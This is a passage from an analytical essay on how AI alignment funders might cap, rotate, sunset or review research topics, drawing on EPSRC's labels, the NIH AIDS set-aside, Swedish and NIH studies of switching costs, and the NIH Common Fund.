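| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The daggers marked three topics with a high bar for proposals, but they don't show which topics were crowded. One topic was designing new, more transparent kinds of language model, for which applicants had to aim to build a working model that met a certain standard. The other two were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and "moonshots", entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy considered both important. It described conceptual questions as extremely hard to reason about well, and wanted new plans because current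 approaches might all fail. The high bar probably reflected how difficult such proposals are to judge. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

It addressed crowding more specifically in the area on finding how models represent concepts. There it called on researchers to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders (small networks used for sparse coding), which it described as the most widely studied approach. The area had no dagger, so a team using a different method had to meet only the ordinary bar.

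Open Philanthropy could also spend substantially more than its $40 million budget if the proposals were good enough, and was willing to fund work outside the 21 areas. Strong proposals in one area therefore didn't have to take money from another. Staff time was a tighter limit, and daggers saved some of it by discouraging proposals that would have been slow to assess.

The marks record what Open Philanthropy wanted, which may differ from what it funded. A tally of awards by area would show where the money went, but starred areas could receive more because researchers changed topics or relabelled existing plans, or because staff were more generous. To tell these explanations apart, the funder would also need to compare the applications with the same researchers' earlier work.

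### EPSRC's grow, maintain and reduce labels

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's largest public funder in those fields, tried to steer a much larger portfolio. In 2011, with its budget frozen in cash terms, it divided its work into 113 areas and began to announce which ones it would grow, maintain or reduce as a share of its spending, under a programme called Shaping Capability. It based these decisions on the quality of British research in each area, its existing capacity, and its expected importance to the country over the next 10 to 50 years.

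The first announcement, in July 2011, marked seven of 29 areas for reduction, including synthetic organic chemistry, which develops ways to build carbon-based molecules. Two chemists, supported by 100 colleagues, wrote to the prime minister and the *Guardian*, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The EPSRC Shaping Capability programme*. The society agreed with other learned bodies to ask EPSRC to pause. In another open letter, 77 scientists, including the Nobel laureate Harry Kroto, complained that unqualified staff were making decisions without consulting researchers.

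EPSRC postponed its second announcement to allow more consultation. As Jump reported in *Majority unscarred by EPSRC's final cuts* (2012), it then marked only seven of the remaining 83 areas for reduction. Its chief executive, David Delpy, denied that the protests had made it more cautious. The proportion of areas marked for reduction fell from 24% to 8%, but the later announcements covered different subjects, so the drop doesn't prove him wrong.

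The labels did not come with a budget for each area. EPSRC staff told review panels how they thought a proposal fitted the plan, but the panels still produced one ranking, and EPSRC based its decisions on that alone. The panels had tried ranking quality and national importance separately and then combining the results. *Juggling act earns EPSRC mixed reviews* (Jump, 2012) reports that they stopped because members already took everything into account in the main ranking. EPSRC hoped that the briefings and its message to universities would be enough to shift funding between areas.

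Spending moved in the intended direction in most of the labelled areas. EPSRC compared each area's share of its budget in April 2011 and April 2014, and Jump (2015) reported the changes in *EPSRC funding shifts power up energy research*. His totals imply the following breakdown.

| Label | Areas | Share grew | Share shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Maintain | 82 | 44 | 38 |
| Reduce | 14 | 1 | 13 |

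The sizes of the changes fitted the plan less well. Synthetic organic chemistry lost 0.79 percentage points, the most of any area marked for reduction and a large drop given that the average area receives about 0.9% of the budget. But the built environment (1.32 points), sensors and instrumentation (1.04), and engineering design (0.94) all lost more, although EPSRC had meant to maintain them. Manufacturing technologies, which EPSRC had also meant to maintain, gained 0.98 points and became the largest area. EPSRC drew up action plans for 16 areas, some of which had moved in the wrong direction.

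It is hard to know how much of the change the labels caused. EPSRC may have marked some areas for reduction because they were already shrinking, or marked energy research for growth when the government was about to support it anyway. Nobody left a random set of areas unlabelled for comparison. Still, 27 of 31 labelled areas moved as planned, even though reviewers kept control of the ranking. Researchers may have responded to the labels by changing what they applied for.

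In 2017 EPSRC repeated the exercise under the name Balancing Capability, after 18 months of consultation. It marked 12 of 111 areas to grow, nine to reduce and 90 to maintain. According to an article from *Research Fortnight* on the University of Lincoln's research blog, EPSRC's new chief executive, Philip Nelson, said the labels would count only when panels ranked two excellent proposals equally. EPSRC gave a figure for just one area, medical imaging, which it expected to shrink from £92 million to £73 million over five years.

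Synthetic organic chemistry moved back to "maintain", which reassured chemists who had feared that a "reduce" label would be permanent. Another apparent reduction was administrative. EPSRC planned to abolish its "chemical structure" area and count the work elsewhere, which the chair of its advisory team described as a rebadging, according to Chemistry World. A comparison of spending by area before and after the change would have wrongly suggested a cut.

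Mark Blamire, a Cambridge materials scientist, studied superconductivity, one of the nine areas marked for reduction. He thought even a tie-break label could do harm, because if researchers stopped applying, the area might shrink faster than EPSRC intended. Nelson urged researchers not to overreact. The 2014 figures give Blamire's worry some support, since areas had lost large shares without any fixed limit, but the figures don't include the number of applications.

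EPSRC, now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), replaced the periodic exercise with continuous monitoring in July 2018. UKRI's *Managing our portfolio and priorities* reports that EPSRC has since updated its strategies for 23 areas and closed three, leaving existing grants in those areas active. One of the closed areas was resource efficiency. It had been secondary to another area in every proposal that mentioned it, so a funder that assigned each grant to one main topic would have recorded no spending on it.

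An alignment funder could easily copy the labels, but they might have a stronger effect than they had in Britain. An EPSRC area could contain many established university groups with teaching posts, whereas researchers at an alignment nonprofit may depend on one funder for their salaries. A "reduce" label from Coefficient Giving could lead them to leave a topic before any reviewer had applied the rule.

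### The NIH AIDS set-aside

NIH's policy on AIDS research lasted much longer than EPSRC's labels. In the early 1990s, NIH agreed with Congress to spend 10% of its budget on the disease. It was already spending close to that, 9.7% around 1990 according to a National Academies report. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*, most patients at the time survived less than a year, and pressure from the groups hardest hit, especially gay activists, was essential to keeping the policy in place.

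The policy set aside 10% of NIH's budget for AIDS research, but because NIH treated 10% as the amount to spend, it also worked as a cap. Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, so a tenth of it rose from $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion without any new judgement about AIDS research. When NIH's budget growth slowed to between 1% and about 3% in most years, the tenth grew just as slowly. In 2015 AIDS research received about $3 billion of a $30.3 billion budget, still almost exactly 10%.

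By then, treatment had turned AIDS into a disease people could live with for decades, and NIH began to narrow what the money could pay for. In August 2015, the NIH director's *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (Collins, 2015) listed five priorities: preventing infections, better therapies, a cure, illnesses that accompany HIV, and basic research and training that support the other aims. Staff then examined the projects due to compete for renewal in the 2016 financial year. Projects they rated low priority would lose access to AIDS money, and the money freed would go into a common pool for more relevant work.

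KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research* reported that in December NIH dropped the 10% share and announced that it would redirect $65 million that year. This is about 2% of the AIDS budget, but the review covered only projects up for renewal. If those projects received about a quarter of the money, matching their share of grantees across NIH, staff redirected nearly 9% of what they examined. The estimate is rough, and a low-priority project was not necessarily mislabelled, but the result suggests that some guaranteed money had gone to work that NIH would not have chosen for the topic in open competition.

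KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16* reported that AIDS research funding would stay flat that year while NIH's budget rose by $2 billion, so there was no sudden cut. *Lifting All Boats*, from the advocacy group amfAR, estimated that the end of the policy cost HIV research $600 million between 2014 and 2017. It dates the change to 2014, when the 10% instruction disappeared from NIH's budget. The $600 million appears to be the gap between AIDS research spending and 10% of NIH's growing budget, rather than a fall in spending. With AIDS research flat at $3 billion, that gap would have been about $230 million in 2016 and at least $390 million in 2017, which together roughly match amfAR's total.

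AIDS research's share of the NIH budget fell a great deal over a longer period. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026) puts AIDS research funding at $3.29 billion in both 2025 and 2026, about 10% more than in 2015 before inflation. NIH's total budget had reached $47.7 billion by 2023, excluding $1.5 billion for ARPA-H, a new health research agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2023). $3.29 billion is about 7% of that. The president's request for 2027 would cut AIDS research funding by 18%, to $2.69 billion, and reduce the number of new and renewed grants from 484 to 219.

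After the set-aside ended, AIDS researchers kept one form of special treatment, their own application dates, which NIH had created early in the epidemic to speed up funding. UCSF's *NIH Removes AIDS-Specific Application Due Dates* reports that NIH will drop these dates for applications its advisory councils review from January 2027 onward, because they have become an administrative burden and no longer give applicants a clear advantage.

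From the 2016 budget onwards, meanwhile, Congress's appropriations committees reserved specific sums for research on another disease, Alzheimer's. In 2014 they had declined to do so, warning that fixing an amount would set a "dangerous precedent" and could politicise peer review.

The AIDS case suggests that fixed percentages are risky in a field whose budget changes quickly. At Coefficient Giving, a topic held at 10% of AI grants could go from about $40 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, even if it lacked enough good proposals. If the budget later fell by half, the topic would lose half its money when its grantees had the fewest alternatives. A fixed sum, adjusted annually, would require someone to decide each year how much the topic needs.

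### When the capped topic has the better proposals

Researchers who object to caps usually argue that funding should follow quality. They could point to EPSRC's plan to reduce its support for mathematical physics, a subject in which EPSRC's own international review had rated British work highly. Michael Duff, a theoretical physicist at Imperial College London, called the decision a "spectacular own goal". EPSRC replied that capacity in the subject had grown so much over a decade that keeping support at the same level could weaken other important areas. Both sides could be right, because the review assessed the quality of the research, while EPSRC was deciding how much more of it to fund.

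If a funder ranks all the proposals in a round together, a cap on one topic excludes the lowest-ranked proposals on that topic that would otherwise have been funded. These may still be better than proposals the funder accepts on other topics. If the funder decides on proposals as they arrive, a fixed cap can exclude the best one simply because it came last.

Rejecting a higher-scoring proposal can make sense because its value depends on what the funder already supports. Suppose reviewers give a proposal on a crowded topic 9 points and one on a neglected topic 7, each judged as if nothing similar existed. If existing projects will produce a fraction r of what the first proposal offers, its additional value is 9 × (1 − r). The funder should prefer the second proposal when r is more than 2/9, or about 22%.

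Two teams applying the same interpretability method to similar models could plausibly overlap that much. A team testing whether the popular method works at all is much less likely to, although a cap would count all three teams under the same topic. Declining returns are therefore a reason to be sceptical of the typical extra proposal, but they are weak evidence about any particular one. This is a reason to prefer a higher bar for extra proposals over a fixed limit, provided that reviewers know what the funder already supports and score the overlap.

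The formula also assumes that topics don't depend on each other. Paul Clarke, one of the chemists behind the 2011 letter, asked why EPSRC wanted catalysis to grow while it reduced synthesis and surface science, the two areas he said catalysis depended on. Alignment topics can depend on each other too. In a starred area on making models robust, Open Philanthropy's guide suggested a project that would use sparse autoencoders to describe a model's internal states more realistically. A funder that capped work on sparse autoencoders might slow research it was especially eager to support.

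## Changing the priority list on a schedule

Most funders change their topics from time to time, but applicants usually find out only when a new request for proposals appears. Until then, they can't tell whether a topic will last five months or five years. With a rotating priority list, they know in advance when the topics will change, even if nobody has chosen the next ones yet.

The funder can also announce the order of topics in advance. A timetable up to 2033 would let researchers plan furthest ahead, but some topics would probably be out of date before their round. In a fast-moving field, it seems safer to set the dates many years ahead but name the topics only one round ahead.

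### Designing a rotation

Suppose a funder has 21 topics, as in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and opens seven of them to applications each year in rotation. Each topic is then open for one year and closed for two. More generally, if k of N topics are open at once and each stays open for L years, each topic is closed for L(N/k − 1) years between openings.

| Topics open at once, out of 21 | Each stays open for | Then stays closed for |
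|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 7 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 14 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 14 | 4 years | 2 years |

Longer openings bring longer closures, unless the funder opens more topics at once.

A closed topic takes no new applications, but existing grants continue, so the length of the grants matters as much as the rotation. With seven topics open, each gets about $5.7 million when its turn comes, compared with $1.9 million a year if all 21 were always open. But if the funder pays out the $5.7 million over three years, the topic receives the same $1.9 million a year as it would without rotation. Rotation still changes when researchers can apply, and it lets reviewers compare three years' worth of proposals on a topic at once.

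One-year grants would make support much less steady. A student who starts a five-year doctorate when the topic opens could get money in the first and fourth years, while a student who starts a year later could get it only in the third. Three-year grants could cover the first student's whole doctorate if the supervisor wins both times. A supervisor who loses in the fourth year has to wait three years for another chance.

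Short projects have a similar problem. A one-year project that starts when the topic opens ends just as the topic closes, so any follow-up has to wait two years. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from announcement to first awards. At that pace, applicants in a one-year window would get their decisions with less than half the window left, too late to apply again with results.

The funder also has to decide whether to replace all seven topics at once. If it does, everyone working on them loses priority on the same day, and staff have to describe seven new topics. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises placements with Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, writing one section of a call usually takes a time-consuming literature review and conversations with many outside people. If each topic stays open for three years, the funder could replace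 two or three each year. Researchers whose topic closed could still choose among four or five others that reviewers already knew how to assess.

Either staff or outside researchers could pick the next list. Staff know what the funder already supports, but they tend to know some topics better than others, and if they rotated among their favourites, they would keep leaving out the rest. Outside researchers know more topics, but each has an interest in seeing their own chosen. One compromise is to let researchers nominate topics and have staff or a changing panel select from the nominations.

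Finally, the funder can keep part of the money open to any topic. The UK AI Security Institute names priority areas for its Challenge Fund but also welcomes proposals on other subjects, without saying how much money those proposals can receive. With a fixed share, applicants would know how much was available. If the funder in the example kept $12 million open, the seven listed topics would get $4 million each, and groups working on the other 14 could still apply every year. Those groups would also have less reason to disguise their work as something on the list.

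### What alignment funders have done

None of the main alignment funders appears to rotate its topics on a published schedule. Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals listed four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, better use of human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. By 2025 interpretability had grown into a group of seven areas on model transparency, and truthfulness no longer had its own heading. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that year that its priorities would probably change again, but gave no date.

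Coefficient Giving seems to expect to issue more calls, since MATS lists writing a section of a future call as a possible task for its fellows. But if the call cost the planned $40 million, it accounted for only about a quarter of the more than $150 million in grants that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made in 2025. Rotating the list would not have affected the rest unless the team also applied the list to renewals and to the organisations it helps create.

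The UK AI Security Institute has funded a different subject with each grant scheme. Its first, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI-related risks. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with four security challenges, and the Alignment Project followed in July. Applications for the first scheme have closed, and the institute gives no date for reopening it, so a group that missed it can't tell whether to wait. A second round of the Alignment Project would have allowed a direct comparison of two priority lists, but that round is now unlikely in 2026.

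Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call had three aims: characterising misalignment, developing measurements and interventions that generalise, and overseeing superhuman AI and multi-agent systems. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists projects of one to three years and two tiers of grants, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. Most of the topics on Open Philanthropy's list would fit one of these aims. Changing aims this broad would probably make little difference to who could apply.

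The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks and themes, such as freedom, fairness and climate, are even broader. The fund could change all of them without moving any money between, say, interpretability and control.

### Rotations in other sciences

Some research councils replace topics regularly. The German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder, selects new Priority Programmes every year from topics that researchers propose, and usually supports each for six years, which is long enough for a doctorate. Because the programmes start in different years, they don't all end together. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's Convergence Accelerator, launched in 2019, opened new tracks each year. Teams had up to a year to plan, and those that passed a second selection had two more years to build something people could use. This timetable suits a prototype better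 than a new research group. Neither funder promised that a topic would return.

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research is an independent foundation that spends around 600 million kronor (about $60 million) a year. It publishes two or three funding calls annually and changes their topics each year. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, tested whether the foundation's 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 moved researchers towards the chosen topics. The calls drew 1,234 applications, and 152 were funded.

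They measured how closely the titles and abstracts of each researcher's publications matched the wording of the call, from five years before it to five years after. They then compared applicants with similar researchers in Sweden who could have applied but didn't. After the call, applicants moved towards its topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants did. The figure for unsuccessful applicants was 11.6%, and successful applicants moved no further than unsuccessful ones.

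Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application gives researchers ideas and contacts that they use even when they lose. If so, a call can influence about eight applicants for every one the foundation pays. This would fit EPSRC's experience, where areas grew or shrank as planned although the labels carried no budgets. But researchers who were already planning to move may have been more likely to apply. The groups followed similar trends before the call, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since researchers' earlier papers wouldn't show that they planned to move the next year.

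The study may also have missed an effect of winning. It included only 152 winning applications, and a winner with several projects could publish on the call's topic without much changing the average of all their papers. Even so, an alignment funder should not assume that the people it funds will change direction more than those it turns down.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The best-known estimate of switching costs comes from economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which studied how biomedical scientists responded to NIH calls on set topics. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). NIH staff told Myers they used such calls to fill gaps in what they supported. Congress also asked for work on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak,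 for example, it requested research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens.

Myers inferred the cost of moving from scientists' decisions about whether to apply. In a simplified form of his model, the value of applying is

V = W(s, p, n) − C(s),

where W is the expected benefit and C the cost of entering. The similarity between the scientist's past work and the call is s, the money on offer is p, and n is the number of competitors the scientist expects. A scientist further from the topic is less likely to apply, but more money makes applying more attractive. By comparing the two effects, Myers could calculate how much extra money would make up for a given distance.

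Myers measured distance with an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Two documents count as more similar if they repeatedly use the same rare terms. He illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project. A DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average, and a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses would be unusually distant.

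The dengue project differs from the average one by one standard deviation. To compensate a scientist for a move of that size, NIH would have to quadruple the funding they could expect. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, puts the extra cost at $1 million a year, implying a starting point of about $330,000 a year. For a 30% change in a scientist's work, Myers puts the figure at roughly $4 million, more than NIH awards under any common type of grant.

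These are expected amounts, which depend on the chance of winning as well as the size of the grant. A $300,000 grant with a 10% chance of success is worth $30,000 in expectation. The funder could quadruple that by raising either the grant to $1.2 million or the chance of success to 40%. Either way, it has to commit four times as much money per applicant.

A call for proposals on a set topic mostly attracts scientists who already work close to it. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic has roughly 100 times the effect on the likelihood of applying that being at the 80th percentile of closeness has. The amount of money on offer matters much less.

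That can still be a good use of money. In the published paper, Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The earlier version found that targeted and open research had about equal costs and benefits. A funder can therefore use a call for proposals to get the best existing work on a topic, but needs far more money to recruit people from elsewhere.

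Winning did change what scientists published. NIH groups proposals by scientific subject for review, but its institutes pay for them from separate budgets, so equally good proposals can have different chances of funding. Myers compared the scientists who submitted such proposals. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

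This result conflicts with the Swedish one. The NIH comparison probably isolates the effect of money better, because the differences in budgets were unrelated to the scientists' plans. But NIH's calls were narrower, so a change of direction may have been easier to detect.

Myers's estimate of switching costs could be too high or too low for a rotating list. NIH staff often chose topics that scientists had neglected, so part of the estimate may reflect how unattractive those topics were. A one-off call also gives scientists little time to benefit from switching. If they knew the topic would open again in three years, they might accept less funding to switch. If the rotation didn't promise that the topic would return, they might want more, since they could soon have to switch again.

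### Renewals for researchers who change direction

Researchers who follow a changing list may also find it harder to get further support. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of NIH's standard grants between 1980 and 2015. They used the publications from each grant to measure how far investigators had moved from their earlier work. The 10% who moved furthest had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points lower than the 10% who moved least, a relative drop of 15.2%. These figures imply renewal rates of about 38% and 45%.

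Novel research had higher renewal rates, while research that changed direction had lower ones, so reviewers don't seem to have objected to new ideas as such. According to the abstract of the Azoulay and Greenblatt paper, the penalty for risk-taking in general was greater for new investigators. If the same is true of changing direction, a rotating list would be hardest on people who recently started their own groups.

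The study can't show that reviewers caused the whole difference. Investigators who had changed topics may not have applied to renew the old grant, and the public data include only successful applications. For the same reason, the study leaves out people whose first proposal on a new topic failed. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the penalty.

Funders may be causing part of the switching cost that Myers measured. In his model, similarity affects the expected benefit of applying as well as the cost. If reviewers prefer applicants with a record in the topic, an outsider has worse odds and needs a bigger grant to make applying worthwhile. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick awards, in which 78% said they would change their research considerably if funders did not constrain them, and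 some wanted to move to new topics. Saying this in a survey is easier than moving, but the answers suggest that reluctance to change is only part of the problem.

An alignment funder could make this part of the move easier by telling reviewers to judge newcomers on general research ability. It could also fund the move itself. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. The Simons Foundation has since created one for scientists and mathematicians, the Pivot Fellowship, which launched in 2022 according to Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*.

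### Are moves cheaper in machine learning?

Changing topic probably costs less in alignment research than in biomedicine, but nobody seems to have repeated Myers's estimate for alignment. In biomedicine, a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Alignment researchers can use the same computers and often the same models after changing topic. Open Philanthropy expected individual projects to last between six months and two years, while NIH's standard grants run for three to five years. Open Philanthropy also reported that many researchers had moved into safety and done useful work there, and it invited applicants who had barely thought about its topics before.

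Changing the priority list wastes more grant time when newcomers take longer to become productive. Someone who needs three months loses a quarter of a one-year grant, but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Someone who needs a year loses all of the one-year grant. A rotation that suits a programmer with a finished codebase could be much too fast for a new university group that has to recruit students.

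How easily a team can switch topics also depends on which topics follow each other. Open Philanthropy's research area on applying interpretability covers steering models, making them forget dangerous knowledge, and finding inputs that cause failures. A team that can already work with a model's internal activity could move between these without starting again. Moving to the theory of why models generalise would require different mathematics and probably different colleagues. A funder can make it easier to switch by scheduling related topics one after another.

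AI agents that write code and run experiments should shorten the practical part of switching to a new research topic, such as reproducing earlier results. They help less with learning which questions experts consider settled or with earning those experts' trust. They also make it easier for applicants to write a convincing proposal on a topic they hardly know. Easier switching could therefore increase the number of both able and superficial newcomers, and the funder would have to tell them apart.

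### How a rotation can fail

Researchers can most easily respond to a new list by rewording an old proposal, as some reportedly did for the Alzheimer's money. A rotating list gives them a reason to do this each time it changes. The funder would then record new topics every year while the research stayed the same. The Swedish result is consistent with this, but rewording is only one possible explanation.

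Screening catches some of these proposals. The Swedish foundation's panels turned down just over half of all applications before outside review because they were off topic or looked less promising. But panels can judge only what applicants promise, so a funder can also check afterwards by comparing grantees' papers with their earlier work and with the call, as Mancuso and Broström did.

Other researchers will do what they promised and then leave. In Myers's data, winners drifted away from the topic after four to five years, about when a standard NIH grant would end. That is fine if the funder wanted a particular tool or set of experiments, but a poor result if it hoped to establish a lasting community, as it might for scalable oversight, where methods will need revising as models improve. The less time a topic stays on the priority list, the more sense it makes for a new entrant to choose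 work that produces a quick paper.

Each opening can also bring a rush of proposals. If 20 groups a year have a worthwhile idea on a topic, a funder that opens the topic once every three years could receive 60 proposals at once. Its total workload doesn't have to rise, because other topics are closed, but it needs three times as many reviews from the few people who know the topic as it would if the topic opened every year. Some groups will also apply with half-formed ideas because the next opening is years away.

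Rejected applicants are also worse off in such a system. The Swedish calls attracted an average of 59 applications each and funded about seven. The other 52 or so applicants had prepared a proposal for a call that might never be repeated. Applicants rejected from NIH's set-topic calls can't resubmit to the same call, but they can revise the proposal and enter it in the open competition. An alignment funder could offer the same option if it kept enough of its budget open to any topic to give these applicants a real chance.

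## Ending or reviewing a funded direction on a set date

A sunset clause ends funding for a direction on a set date unless someone renews it. This is more final than dropping a topic from a rotating priority list, since that topic may come back. A scheduled review can use the same date, reviewers and evidence as a sunset clause, but funding continues if nobody reaches a decision.

Alignment funders are short of staff, so they could realistically miss a decision. A board can postpone the item, reviewers can disagree, or the manager who understood the direction may have left. The funder therefore has to choose in advance whether it would rather risk wrongly ending a direction or wrongly continuing it.

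### Choosing the default

Call a direction spent if further money would do more good elsewhere, and let p be the probability that the direction still deserves its money on the set date. Continuing a spent direction costs C, and ending a good one costs E. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × E under a sunset clause and (1 − p) × C under a scheduled review. Expiry is the better default when

(1 − p) × C > p × E.

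Suppose p is 0.6, C is 1 and E is 2. The expected loss is then 0.4 under a scheduled review and 1.2 under a sunset clause, so the funder should choose the review. The two losses are equal when p = C/(C + E), which is one-third here, so a sunset clause would be better only if the funder thought the direction was more than twice as likely to be spent as good. If C were 2 and E were 1, the threshold would be two-thirds, and a sunset clause would be better at p = 0.6.

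C is mostly the money spent before the next review, so frequent reviews keep it small. E is mostly the cost of rebuilding, which is high if teams scatter and take unwritten knowledge with them, and low if the same people could apply to a new call for proposals a year later.

The default probably affects whether anyone acts, although the rule assumes it doesn't. Grantees have good reason to press for a decision when their money is about to stop, while few people gain from pressing a funder to end a direction. In the first example, suppose that someone rescues a good direction from expiry 90% of the time, but stops a spent one at a scheduled review only half the time. The expected loss is then 0.12 under the sunset clause and 0.20 under the review, so expiry is better.

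But grantees in a spent direction will also press for renewal. If they succeed 30% of the time, the sunset clause loses another 0.12, and the scheduled review is again the better option. With numbers this close, the choice of default matters less than whether the people who decide on renewal can resist effective lobbying.

### How long the term should be

A direction becomes less likely to deserve funding the longer it runs. If a good direction has the same chance h of becoming exhausted each year, the probability that it is still good after t years is (1 − h)^t. The table shows how long this probability takes to fall to the point where ending the funding is a better default than renewing it.

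| Yearly chance of becoming spent | Ending a good direction costs twice as much as continuing a spent one | Continuing a spent direction costs twice as much as ending a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 4.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 30% | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |

Nobody has measured h for alignment topics, so a funder would have to guess it. But the table gives some support for combining the two rules, with a scheduled review while the direction is young, for example after three years, and a sunset clause later, for example after six.

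Very short terms leave reviewers with little to judge. The Alignment Project took almost seven months to make its first awards. If a two-year programme took as long and gave grantees six months' notice of the review's outcome, reviewers would have to decide in month 18, when the oldest grants were 11 months old. In a three-year programme with the same timings, the oldest grants would be 23 months old. For projects of up to two years, three years is therefore about the shortest programme term that lets reviewers see most of the longest projects.

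### Criteria, reviewers and outcomes

The funder should write the review criteria before it makes the first grant, because by the time of the review everyone involved will know which tests the direction would pass. Useful criteria name a task, a simpler method that the research has to beat, and someone outside the funded groups to run the comparison. Almost any programme would meet a criterion like "progress in understanding models".

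Finding reviewers who don't depend on the direction is harder. The people who know it best usually work on it, and researchers in neighbouring topics may expect to receive its money if it ends. The funder can reduce the second problem by returning the money to its general budget, so that no reviewer's topic has priority for it. The funder can also hear evidence from specialists but leave the vote to people whose income doesn't depend on the outcome, such as researchers from other parts of machine learning or retired academics.

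Reviewers who can only continue or end a direction will tend to continue it, because ending it puts people out of work. The choice is less stark if they can also shrink the direction to the part that still produces results, or hand it over to a company, university or other funder. They should be able to renew it in full only once. Otherwise each renewal makes the next one seem routine, and the sunset clause gradually becomes a scheduled review.

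When a direction ends, a tie-off grant gives each grantee time to finish or find other support. The funder should reserve money for these grants at the start, because staff will be tempted to skip them if the money has to come out of the next programme. For a direction that receives $6 million a year for five years, a further year at half that rate costs $3 million, or a tenth of the original budget.

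A funder can also taper its support, as the NIH did with BUILD, a programme to increase the diversity of students in biomedical research. *A cross-case analysis of developing program sustainability and institutionalization in early stages*, a study of BUILD, reports that the universities knew from the beginning that they could receive money for at most ten years. To get funding for the second five years, they had to plan how each activity would continue and reduce their reliance on the grant by 25% each year.

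A taper like this needs a precise definition. If the payment falls each year by 25% of the first year's amount, a grant that starts at $1 million a year reaches zero in the fifth year and pays $2.5 million in total. If it falls by 25% of the previous year's amount, the fifth payment is about $316,000 and the five-year total is about $3.05 million.

The study also suggests that during the first five years universities may have paid less attention to what would happen after the grant ended, although they knew about the limit. A distant end date may not be enough to make grantees prepare, so a funder could ask for a plan well before the last renewal.

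### The NIH Common Fund's ten-year limit

The NIH Common Fund is probably the longest-running example of a sunset rule for research directions. It pays for work that doesn't fit any one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, and it began in 2004 under another name with 28 initiatives. A programme has up to ten years to reach its goals and then must leave the fund, which makes room for new ones. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, called the fund "our venture capital space" and said many programmes would get only five years, according to a review of its first decade in the chemistry news magazine C&EN (2014).

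The NIH Common Fund expects some directions to continue after its funding ends. According to its *Common Fund Program Lifecycle*, a finished programme either leads the institutes to fund related research or has its tools and data transferred to an institute or another organisation that finds them useful.

Some programmes managed this. The Human Microbiome Project started in 2007 and spent five years describing which microbes live on and in different parts of the human body. By 2014, several institutes were supporting disease-specific projects that had grown out of it.

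The Interdisciplinary Research programme ended less well. It set up many centres to work across NIH's institutes, and some were notably successful, according to Jeremy Berg, a former head of one of the institutes. But because the centres' work spanned institutes, as the programme intended, no institute was an obvious home for them when the programme expired in 2012, and some closed.

The organisers of Molecular Libraries, which gave academic scientists access to small molecules for testing, hoped the institutes would take over its cost, but budgets were tight and they didn't. Collins still counted the programme as a success because it had studied about 390,000 compounds and introduced methods previously used mainly by drug companies. Tools like these can remain useful after a programme's funding ends, but someone has to pay to maintain them.

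These accounts come from people who ran NIH or one of its institutes, so they can't replace an independent evaluation. They are most convincing about the failures, which NIH's leaders had little reason to invent. They can't show whether the limit did more good than harm overall, because nobody ran similar programmes without one.

#### A handover with five years' notice

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, in which clinicians and researchers work together to diagnose patients whom other doctors could not diagnose, joined the Common Fund in 2013. When its second phase began in 2018, NIH told the network to plan how to continue after the fund's support ended in 2023. By 2023, it had made more than 600 diagnoses.

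Most of the network's patients have problems in several organs and so belong to no single institute, the same feature that had caused some of the interdisciplinary centres to fail. In *Model organisms contribute to diagnosis and discovery in the undiagnosed diseases network*, researchers who test patients' genetic variants in animals asked at least ten parts of NIH to fund their work jointly. According to *Focus on the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), NIH did adopt a shared approach and made NINDS responsible for the whole network.

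The change still disrupted some clinical sites. According to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, some received no direct NIH funding and could apply only for small sums, and some stopped accepting new participants for a time. But the network grew from 12 clinical sites in its second phase to more than 20, according to NINDS's *NIH funds 12 Diagnostic Centers of Excellence*, though NIH doesn't fund all of them equally.

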